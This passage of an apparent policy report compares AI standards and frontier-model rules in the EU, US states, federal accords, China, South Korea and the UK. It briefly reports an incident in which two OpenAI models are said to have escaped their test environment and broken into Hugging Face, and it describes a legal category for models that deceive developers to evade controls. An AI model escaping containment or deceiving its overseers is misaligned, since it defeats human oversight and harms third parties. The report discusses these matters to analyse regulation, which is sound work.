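The Appellate Body addressed the openness principle in 2012, in a case that Mexico brought over American "dolphin-safe" labels for tuna. Mexico relied on a definition from a regional fisheries agreement that new countries could join only by invitation. The Appellate Body concluded that this definition was not an international standard, because the body behind one must be open to at least all WTO members. The ruling matters for the EU's recent change of course because, if the Commission, Canada and the United Kingdom agreed on a method for evaluating models in a group that others could not freely join, Article 2.4 would not require any government to base its rules on that method. The partners could seek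 wider adoption through ISO and IEC, but they would then have to win over the countries they had left out.

The agreement also does not cover services, which may include models offered over the internet, and the WTO's services agreement refers to international standards in much weaker terms. Article 2.4 applies only when a government decides to regulate, so it cannot be used to make a reluctant government adopt a safety standard.

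According to Du's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, governments must ensure that their central standards bodies follow a code of good practice. For local and private bodies, governments need only take the reasonable measures available to them. Under the code, standards bodies must also start from international standards where these exist.

### The European route from standard to law

The EU has built the most formal link between standards and law. Its product laws define what a product must achieve and leave most of the technical detail to standards. The AI Act uses this method for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in medical devices. For instance, it requires these systems to be accurate and robust but does not specify how accurate they must be.

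The Commission first sends a standardisation request to the European standards bodies, which may accept or refuse it. It sent its AI request to CEN and CENELEC in 2023, before the Act had passed, and later revised it to match the final law. Their joint committee writes the drafts. Other interest groups can take part, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the consumer group ANEC had contributed to that standard from the beginning. Since 2022, EU law has reserved the key decisions on requested standards for national standards bodies, so that companies cannot outvote them.

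When the bodies have approved a standard, the Commission checks whether it meets the request. If it does, the Commission gives it legal effect by citing it in the EU's Official Journal. In its request, the Commission restated the rule from Article 40 of the Act that high-risk systems that conform to a cited standard "are to be presumed to be in conformity" with the requirements the standard covers. An authority can still challenge a product that has this presumption of conformity, but it has to show what is wrong with the product. A company that chooses another method has to show for itself that the method satisfies the law.

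EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI standard to complete this route, and it shows why citation in the Official Journal matters. National bodies finished voting on it on 11 June 2026, according to its catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It had been published by 30 July, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) described it. It gained legal effect only on 14 October, after the Official Journal published the Commission's decision, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Until then, a company that followed the standard in full would have gained no presumption of conformity.

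Harmonised standards remain voluntary, but ignoring them can be expensive. Some product laws let a manufacturer check its own product, instead of paying an outside assessor, if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the AI omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, that cover all the requirements for high-risk AI. A manufacturer that used its own method instead would have to pay for the outside assessment, even if that method were better.

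The arrangement also makes the law depend on how quickly private committees work. Duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards were late. EU lawmakers gave this as one reason for postponing the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Delays by national authorities also contributed.

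Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver a text that falls short of the request or deals poorly with fundamental rights. It can do so only if no suitable standard has been cited or is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, and the Commission must repeal them once it cites a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements. A provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. This gives the Commission some leverage over slow committees, but writing the text would take technical expertise that it relies on those committees to provide.

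Many lawyers object that private bodies should not write texts with so much legal weight. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has cited it. In 2024 it added that the public has an overriding interest in access to such standards, which the standards bodies usually sell. The drafting is still hard for outsiders to follow. On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, asked the Commission to make the work on AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Defenders answer that legislators could not write or update thousands of technical documents, and that a standard drafted by the people who build the products is more likely to work. Both points seem right for test methods. The objection is stronger where a standard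 sets how much risk to other people is acceptable, because engineering expertise does not settle that.

For frontier models, the EU relies for now on a code of practice, which developers can use to show how they meet their duties. The EU wrote in the omnibus that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so a developer that signs one has less legal protection than a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard.

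### How an international text becomes a European one

CEN and CENELEC can base European standards on international work. Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, ISO and CEN share work. Either organisation can lead a project, and the members of both then vote on the same draft in parallel, so a single text can become both an ISO and a European standard. CEN can also adopt an existing ISO standard. The Frankfurt Agreement of 2016, which replaced an earlier arrangement, does the same for IEC and CENELEC but gives more priority to international work, so new electrical projects normally begin in IEC. If CENELEC's members cannot accept the IEC text as it stands, they can add "common modifications", which apply across Europe.

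When CEN and CENELEC adopt an ISO or IEC standard as a European standard, their members must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. ISO and IEC cannot impose this requirement themselves. These members come from more than 30 countries, including some outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Turkey, so one international text can replace dozens of national ones.

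A country can adopt a standard without giving it legal effect. If ISO and CEN approve the same document and the Commission cites it, a manufacturer in Korea that follows it gains the presumption of conformity for products it sells in the EU. The same text is a British Standard in Britain, but any legal advantage there depends on a decision by the British government. If an ISO text does not cover everything that an EU law requires, the Commission can decline to cite it or cite only part of it. European committees have met this problem with AI management standards.

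### Why companies still test twice

Even when two countries make the same standard compulsory, a company may have to prove compliance in each. An authority usually wants results from a laboratory it has approved and can punish. It may doubt that a foreign laboratory is competent, or suspect the laboratory of being lenient towards local manufacturers. The AI omnibus reflects this preference by allowing only assessment bodies designated under the AI Act to carry out the outside assessments the Act requires.

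Mutual recognition agreements are meant to remove the need to test a product again in the importing country. In the traditional kind, each side keeps its own rules. For example, a European laboratory tests products against American requirements, European authorities vouch for the laboratory, and the American regulator accepts its certificates. A product must still satisfy both sets of rules if they differ, but one laboratory can do all the testing before the product ships. In a more ambitious kind, each side accepts products that meet the other's rules because it considers the two sets equivalent. A shared standard makes this kind of agreement much easier to reach.

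Regulators are usually slow to trust each other's inspections and tests. In 1998 the EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement that included inspections of medicine factories. Although the two sides had broadly similar rules on good manufacturing, the American regulator assessed the EU member states' inspectorates one at a time and did not finish recognising them all until July 2019. Mutual recognition has worked better for electrical manufacturers. Under a scheme run by the IEC, a laboratory tests a product once against an IEC standard and certifiers in other countries use its report, though they may ask for extra tests where national requirements differ.

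The AI Act allows a similar arrangement. Under Article 39, an assessment body in a country that has an agreement with the EU can do the work of a European one if it meets equivalent conditions. Such an agreement would help companies that sell high-risk systems but would do little for developers of frontier models, because the Act does not require those developers to obtain a certificate from an outside body before release.

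## Why do European and international AI standards differ?

SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, writes standards for any organisation that wants to manage its use of AI. JTC 21, the European committee, writes them for companies that must show that a particular product complies with the AI Act. Their standards differ mainly for that reason, and a company can fully follow the main international ones without meeting the European requirements.

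### The two committees

SC 42 is a subcommittee of the joint committee through which ISO and IEC write standards for information technology. The two organisations created SC 42 in 2017, and it first met in Beijing in April 2018. The American member of ISO runs its secretariat, and China's member takes part in the drafting. The American and Chinese governments disagree about privacy and free speech, so SC 42 can hardly write one jurisdiction's view of fundamental rights into an international standard.

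CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The committee can adopt SC 42's texts as European standards, which keeps the gap between the European and international levels small, according to The European Files, a policy magazine. The EU prefers to rely on international standards where they fit the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains.

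In 2024, JTC 21's work list for the Act had 37 items, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service. JTC 21 had taken over some of these items from SC 42. The JRC expected a small group of standards developed in Europe to contain most of the requirements, because the international standards did not match the Act's aims in many important areas.

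### What the international standards ask of a company

Any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI, from a hospital to a frontier lab, can seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001. The organisation first decides which parts of its business the management system will cover. Senior managers adopt an AI policy, and staff assess the risks and choose controls. The organisation must then write a statement that lists the controls it applies and justifies any it leaves out from the standard's annex.

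Since July 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out what the certifiers' auditors need to know about AI. Each organisation chooses the scope of its own system, so buyers should check which products and departments a certificate covers.

ISO/IEC 23894, from February 2023, is a guide to managing AI risks. It adapts ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, and adds sources of risk typical of AI, such as poor training data. It contains recommendations but no requirements, so nobody can hold a certificate for it. CEN and CENELEC adopted it as a European standard in 2024, but following it gives a company no presumption of conformity with the AI Act because, as the JRC pointed out, a document that contains only guidance cannot provide one.

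### Risk to the company and risk to other people

ISO/IEC 42001 came out days after the EU's institutions reached a political agreement on the AI Act. In *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (2024), the law firm DLA Piper expected CEN and CENELEC to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 and expected it to become a harmonised standard.

The Commission instead asked for a new standard. It had compared the text with Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system. As it told the European Ombudsman in February 2026, it found "foundational differences" in how the two define risk and in the purpose of their management systems.

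The JRC had described the same problem in 2024. It found that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act protects individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights. The international standards also focus on the organisation, while the Act applies to each product from its design until after its sale. The difference is clearest in risk management. The table compares the guidance in ISO/IEC 23894 with Article 9 of the Act, which the European standard on risk has to turn into practical steps.

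| | ISO/IEC 23894 | AI Act, Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| What a risk is | The effect of uncertainty on the organisation's objectives, for better or worse | The probability of harm combined with its severity |
| What the analysis covers | Whatever the organisation chooses, from one project to the whole business | One AI system, in its intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse |
| What to do about a risk | Avoid it, reduce it, share it through contracts or insurance, accept it, or take more of it to pursue an opportunity | Remove or reduce it through design as far as technically feasible, then control what remains, and give users information and training |
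| How much risk may remain | As much as the organisation's own criteria allow | A level that the provider judges acceptable, which an authority can dispute |
| Testing | The organisation decides how to check that its measures work | The provider must test before sale, against metrics and thresholds set in advance |

Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants, and the software marks down people who have taken long breaks to care for children. The firm expects complaints to cost €200,000 a year, and a redesign would cost €2 million. Under the international guidance, the firm could insure itself against the complaints and leave the software unchanged. Article 9 rules that out if a redesign is technically feasible, because the insurance protects the firm but not the applicants.

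The contrast is less stark than the table suggests. ISO/IEC 42001 also covers effects on people, and a company whose objectives include fair treatment might well redesign the software under either text. But under the international standard, the company decides how much those effects matter.

The meaning of risk also affects the Act's other requirements. Human oversight of a high-risk system must be "effective", and the data used to develop the system must have "appropriate" statistical properties. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, explained that providers are supposed to work out what these words mean for their product from its risks. A provider that had looked mainly at risks to itself could end up with oversight and data that suit its own interests.

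Other parts of the international work suit the EU better, because their subjects depend less on whose interests a company is protecting. The JRC thought that SC 42's classification of transparency information could be a solid foundation for the European transparency standard, and that existing ISO standards on information security and conformity assessment would cover some of what the EU needs. It even found useful clauses in ISO/IEC 42001.

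The Commission's objection is convincing for risk management. It is more debatable for quality management, because JTC 21 might have kept the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and added what was missing. The European standard, EN 18286, gained legal effect almost 34 months after ISO/IEC 42001 was published. A company that sells worldwide may now need to satisfy both, because some customers ask for the international certificate, but that certificate does not give a presumption of conformity with the Act.

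### How the European standards fell behind

In May 2023, the Commission requested standards on ten subjects: risk management, data quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of 30 April 2025.

In 2024 the JRC reported that experts often struggled to agree even on which new standards to write and what each should cover. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards, and the European Commission found problems with their level of detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

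That October the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, and allowed a standard to skip the final vote if it had passed the enquiry stage. Comments from the enquiry would then go into the next edition, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), which describes the measure as "exceptional and temporary". The shortcut saves months, but a mistake that a consumer group spots during the enquiry might take legal effect before anyone corrects it.

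The two organisations aimed to deliver the standards by the last quarter of 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. The EN 18286 draft went to enquiry on 30 October 2025. National bodies were still voting on it in June 2026, so it seems to have gone through a final vote anyway. The cybersecurity draft was due to reach enquiry on 27 August 2025 but did so only on 7 May 2026, according to the iTeh Standards catalogue entry *prEN 18282*.

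In February 2026 the European Commission said it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. It was not planning to write common specifications itself, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### What the digital omnibus changed

EU lawmakers then postponed the duties for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to start. The Commission had proposed linking the new start to the availability of standards or other support. The final law instead sets fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028. Companies can therefore plan with more certainty, but the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

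The European Union also changed who has to comply and how:

- AI in machinery moves to the separate law on machinery, to which the Commission must add matching requirements by August 2028.
- A component counts as a "safety component" only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that merely adds convenience or improves performance does not qualify on the first ground.
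- All small and medium-sized companies, and not just the smallest, may use a simplified quality management system.
- The Commission should ask for further standards that combine the AI requirements with those for particular products, so that manufacturers do not have to test and document the same thing twice.

Systems already on the market are exempt for longer. If a company lawfully sold one unit of a model before the Act's cut-off date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool first sold just before that date could stay outside the rules for years. In the omnibus, the lawmakers said they wanted to ease compliance "without reducing the level of protection". The requirements themselves may be no weaker, but they will not protect people whom these systems assess in the meantime.

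### What is ready in December 2026

EN 18286 appears to be the only standard written for the Act that CEN and CENELEC have published, and the only one the Commission has cited in the Official Journal. It covers how a provider of high-risk AI organises its work, including governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers a company's processes, but it ties them to the duties in Article 17.

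British companies can buy the same text under the name BS EN 18286, which BSI, the national standards body, published on 23 July 2026. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) advertised the presumption of conformity nearly 12 weeks before the Commission's citation made it available.

A provider can therefore gain the presumption for one of the ten subjects in the Commission's request. The cybersecurity standard is forecast to be published on 12 January 2027, and the Commission must then assess it. The Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 or ISO/IEC 23894 under the Act.

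### Who sits in the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, says that large companies dominate JTC 21. It counted 143 members, 55 percent of whom represented companies or consultancies, as *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reported. Another 23 members (16 percent) came from universities and 13 (9 percent) from civil society. The group complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents.

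CEN and CENELEC replied that anyone with an interest can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry, and that they had done more to inform outsiders about AI than was usual for other standards. They cited a website and a newsletter on inclusiveness, which is coordinated by the European Trade Union Confederation and had about 500 subscribers. Their rules restrict working documents to participating organisations.

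The European Commission answered the charge of dominance more directly, citing a survey launched in March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It also argued that writing technical standards requires people who know the technology, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It rejected using the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider.

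The two counts may be closer than they look, because Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies, while a self-employed consultant could have answered the survey as an independent. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the survey results are behind a login, and the membership list on the same platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Publishing the experts' affiliations would settle the question, and the Commission's case for industry expertise gives no reason to keep them secret.

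EU law requires the European standards bodies to encourage participation by small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers, and all four have representatives who follow JTC 21's work. The small-business organisation leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management, so the number of participants alone does not measure influence. In all, 17 organisations have partner or liaison status and can comment on drafts, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

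The EU also pays the four groups to take part. Its annual grants average €1.37 million for the consumer organisation and €366,000 for the trade unions, but these sums must cover every field of standardisation, whereas a large technology company can assign several engineers to AI alone. The Commission acknowledged that such groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process and find it hard to contribute to international standards. The EU's rules on participation do not apply to SC 42, so a concern that consumer groups or unions raise in JTC 21 may have no advocate in SC 42.

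The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, so her request for more transparency is a call for improvement and does not mean that the Commission broke a rule. A chance to act on it may come soon, because the Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology.

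### What the committees offer for frontier models

Neither committee has yet published a standard for testing whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon or could evade its developer's control. The Commission's request to JTC 21 left out the duties of developers of general-purpose models. The Act also allows for harmonised standards on these models, but until those exist, developers can use the code of practice to show that they comply.

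The European standards do apply when a company builds a frontier model into a high-risk product, and the JRC wants them to take account of such designs. If a firm builds its hiring tool with a model from OpenAI, for example, it has to manage the tool's risks and test it. But the firm would be testing how the tool treats job applicants, and would have no reason to find out whether the underlying model can attack a computer network.

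ISO/IEC 42001 can apply directly to frontier developers. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received certification under the standard. The certification covers how the company manages AI, not what its models can do.

SC 42 has also started projects on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, and on assessing systems that generate text. The two committees may find it easier to agree on these than on risk management. A method for counting how often a model helps with a cyberattack gives the same result whether the tester is worried about the company's objectives or the public's safety. If SC 42 finishes such a method, JTC 21 could adopt it with few changes.

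## How far do the rules for the most powerful models agree?

Frontier developers have no harmonised standard, so they work from laws, the European code of practice and promises to governments. Most of these texts call for developers to assess severe risks before release, document how they did so, and report serious incidents to an authority. They differ on which models are covered, how soon a report is due, who checks the developer's work and the penalties for non-compliance.

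### The European Union

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, based on factors such as its test results or number of users.

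Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the developer must test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act does not specify how many tests are enough or how much risk may remain.

The code of practice of July 2025 fills in some of this. Companies that sign it promise to set their own limits for four kinds of risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They test each model against those limits and report the results to the AI Office. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is comparable to one they have already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find anyone qualified. The code gives deadlines for a first incident report, counted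 from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model or its escape;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

The Commission's first list of signatories to the code, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese developer was on the list. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It still has to obey the Act, but must find its own way to demonstrate compliance.

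These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

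The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A less detailed news report, Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026), gives the date as 1 September and the number of recipients as more than 30. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The Commission's publicly known steps have therefore been questions and warnings, which burden a developer far less than a recall would.

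An incident in July had already shown a weakness in the reporting duty. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. The Act covers only models on the EU market, so if OpenAI had not released these two, it may have had no legal duty to report the incident.

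### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers of such models with annual revenue of more than $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, for example through a weapon that the model helped to build. Each developer still decides how likely such an incident must be to justify holding a model back.

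The framework must explain how the developer takes account of national and international standards, so a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 can become part of a company's legal commitments. With each new frontier model, a large developer also publishes a summary of its risk assessment and discloses how much it used outside evaluators, though it does not have to use any.

SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally, while the European rules mostly do not. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. This difference matters because a lab's strongest model is often one it has not released. Anthropic's charts from December 2026 include three internal models, dated August, September and November, and the November model scored well above the company's best public model, according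 to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow and mostly requires that somebody has been hurt, so a break-in that injured nobody might not qualify. The main exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, whereas the highest European fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

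New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it close to California's law, including its compute threshold and revenue test. But New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and repeated violations can bring a penalty of up to $3 million.

### The White House Accord

At federal level, the main text is a two-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers:

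1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

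The Accord is stricter than the California and New York laws in requiring an outside auditor. It also has no compute threshold and applies during training, so a signatory cannot avoid it by using less compute or by not releasing a model. But the company designs the controls and hires the auditor, and the Accord does not specify a level of risk at which the auditor should object.

The signatories agreed on the first dates in early December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" to have the board committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors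 to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December requirement on auditors with just a signed contract. Six companies could also meet the January deadline with six different sets of standards, although they have agreed to meet regularly to work out common ones.

The Accord creates no penalties. Trump called it morally binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Accord leaves open the possibility that Congress will later make its measures law. Five days earlier, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner had introduced a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

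The Accord and the European code have different signatories. Meta accepted the Accord after refusing the code, while Amazon and Microsoft signed the code but not the Accord. Only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and, for safety and security, xAI have committed to both.

The federal government also wants to see models before release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing institute, early access to their models (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). In June an executive order encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access, down from 90 in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). The government kept the framework for these reviews confidential,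 and in September a group of organisations asked Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Until the government releases it, foreign regulators cannot judge whether an American review covers the same things as their own.

### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

Companies' main duties in China depend on who can use a service, not on compute. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The measures exclude models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China.

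China has also gone further than the others in setting pass marks. Its national standard GB/T 45654, which took effect in November 2025, requires a provider to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When assessors draw a sample of 1,000, at least 900 of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The standard is formally voluntary, but officials use it to judge filings, so a company that ignores it is unlikely to get its service approved.

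These tests mostly concern a model's output, including whether it respects the state's political values, discriminates or infringes people's rights. A model could pass them all and still be able to attack a computer network. China's AI Safety Governance Framework does discuss weapons and loss of human control, particularly in its second version, from September 2025, but it is guidance and carries no penalties. In November 2026 the country's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Those standards might bring China's requirements closer to the European and Californian ones if they cover the same dangers.

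South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the European model but uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Developers of systems that reach this threshold and meet some further conditions must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines in the first year. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in Korea.

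In 2024, the United Kingdom's Labour government promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but developers still work with the AI Security Institute, the state's testing body, by voluntary agreement. General laws on data protection, online safety and product liability do apply to these developers.

### The rules side by side

| | What triggers the duty | Risk assessment | Outside testing | Incident reports | Penalties | Does foreign compliance count? |
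|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Required | Expected under the code, with exceptions | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| California | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Required and published | Optional, but its use must be disclosed | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Up to $1 million per violation | No, though some federal rules on incidents may |
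| New York, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Required and published | Optional | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| White House Accord | Signature | Internal controls | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | None | None | Not covered |
| China | A public service that could shape opinion | Required before filing, mostly on content | Optional | 4 hours for larger network incidents at most operators | Orders, suspension, and fines under other laws | No |
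| South Korea | At least 10²⁶ operations and further conditions | Required | Optional | No fixed number of days | Up to 30 million won | No |
| United Kingdom | No specific duty | Voluntary | Voluntary, by the state institute | No specific duty | None specific | Not applicable |

The Chinese deadline comes from general rules on cybersecurity incidents, which do not cover every way in which a model might cause harm.

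### A model between two thresholds

The difference between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ may look like a technicality, but it decides whether some of the leading models fall under a law at all. Engineers estimate training compute with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each about the length of a short word. Training a model with 250 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2.5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

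A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is at three times the EU's threshold and 30 percent of California's. If the developer sells the model in Europe, it must notify the Commission, test for systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires nothing for this model, whatever the developer's revenue. A company that has also trained a model above California's threshold is still a frontier developer, but its duties concern the larger model. New York's and South Korea's rules would not cover the smaller model either. China would require a filing if the model were available to the public there, and the White House Accord would cover it if the developer had signed.

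The model can still pass California's threshold later, because SB 53 also counts the compute a developer uses to improve a model after its initial training. If the developer used another 8 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, the total would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶.

Many leading models may lie in this gap. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A LessWrong user noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so there is no uncounted later stage of training that would take these models over the threshold. Another commenter replied that "most"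 still allows the largest models to have used more. Anthropic has not published a figure for each model, so nobody outside the company can tell which of them SB 53 covers.

In the Hugging Face incident, an AI system broke into another company's computers. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation. California's narrow definition of an incident might have excluded it even without the threshold. Neither the European nor the Californian reporting rules seem to have brought it to light.

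Compute thresholds also weaken over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, for example, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two. It would soon fall below the European threshold as well. Partly for this reason, the Commission can amend its threshold without new legislation. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

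Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, which would bring California into line with the EU. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes the company trains more efficiently. A lower threshold creates a problem for treaties, though. The LessWrong user pointed out that many proposed international agreements depend on monitoring the largest computing clusters. If smaller clusters are enough to train a dangerous model, inspectors have many more places to watch.

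### Compute, perplexity or capability?

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by a different measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower values of both mean better prediction.

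Pachocki reasons that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of text, while later techniques mostly harness it. Perplexity also reflects improvements that a compute threshold misses, because it falls when a lab trains a better model with the same number of operations. Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Sam Altman tying the idea to the White House Accord, whose signatories had promised to work out standards together.

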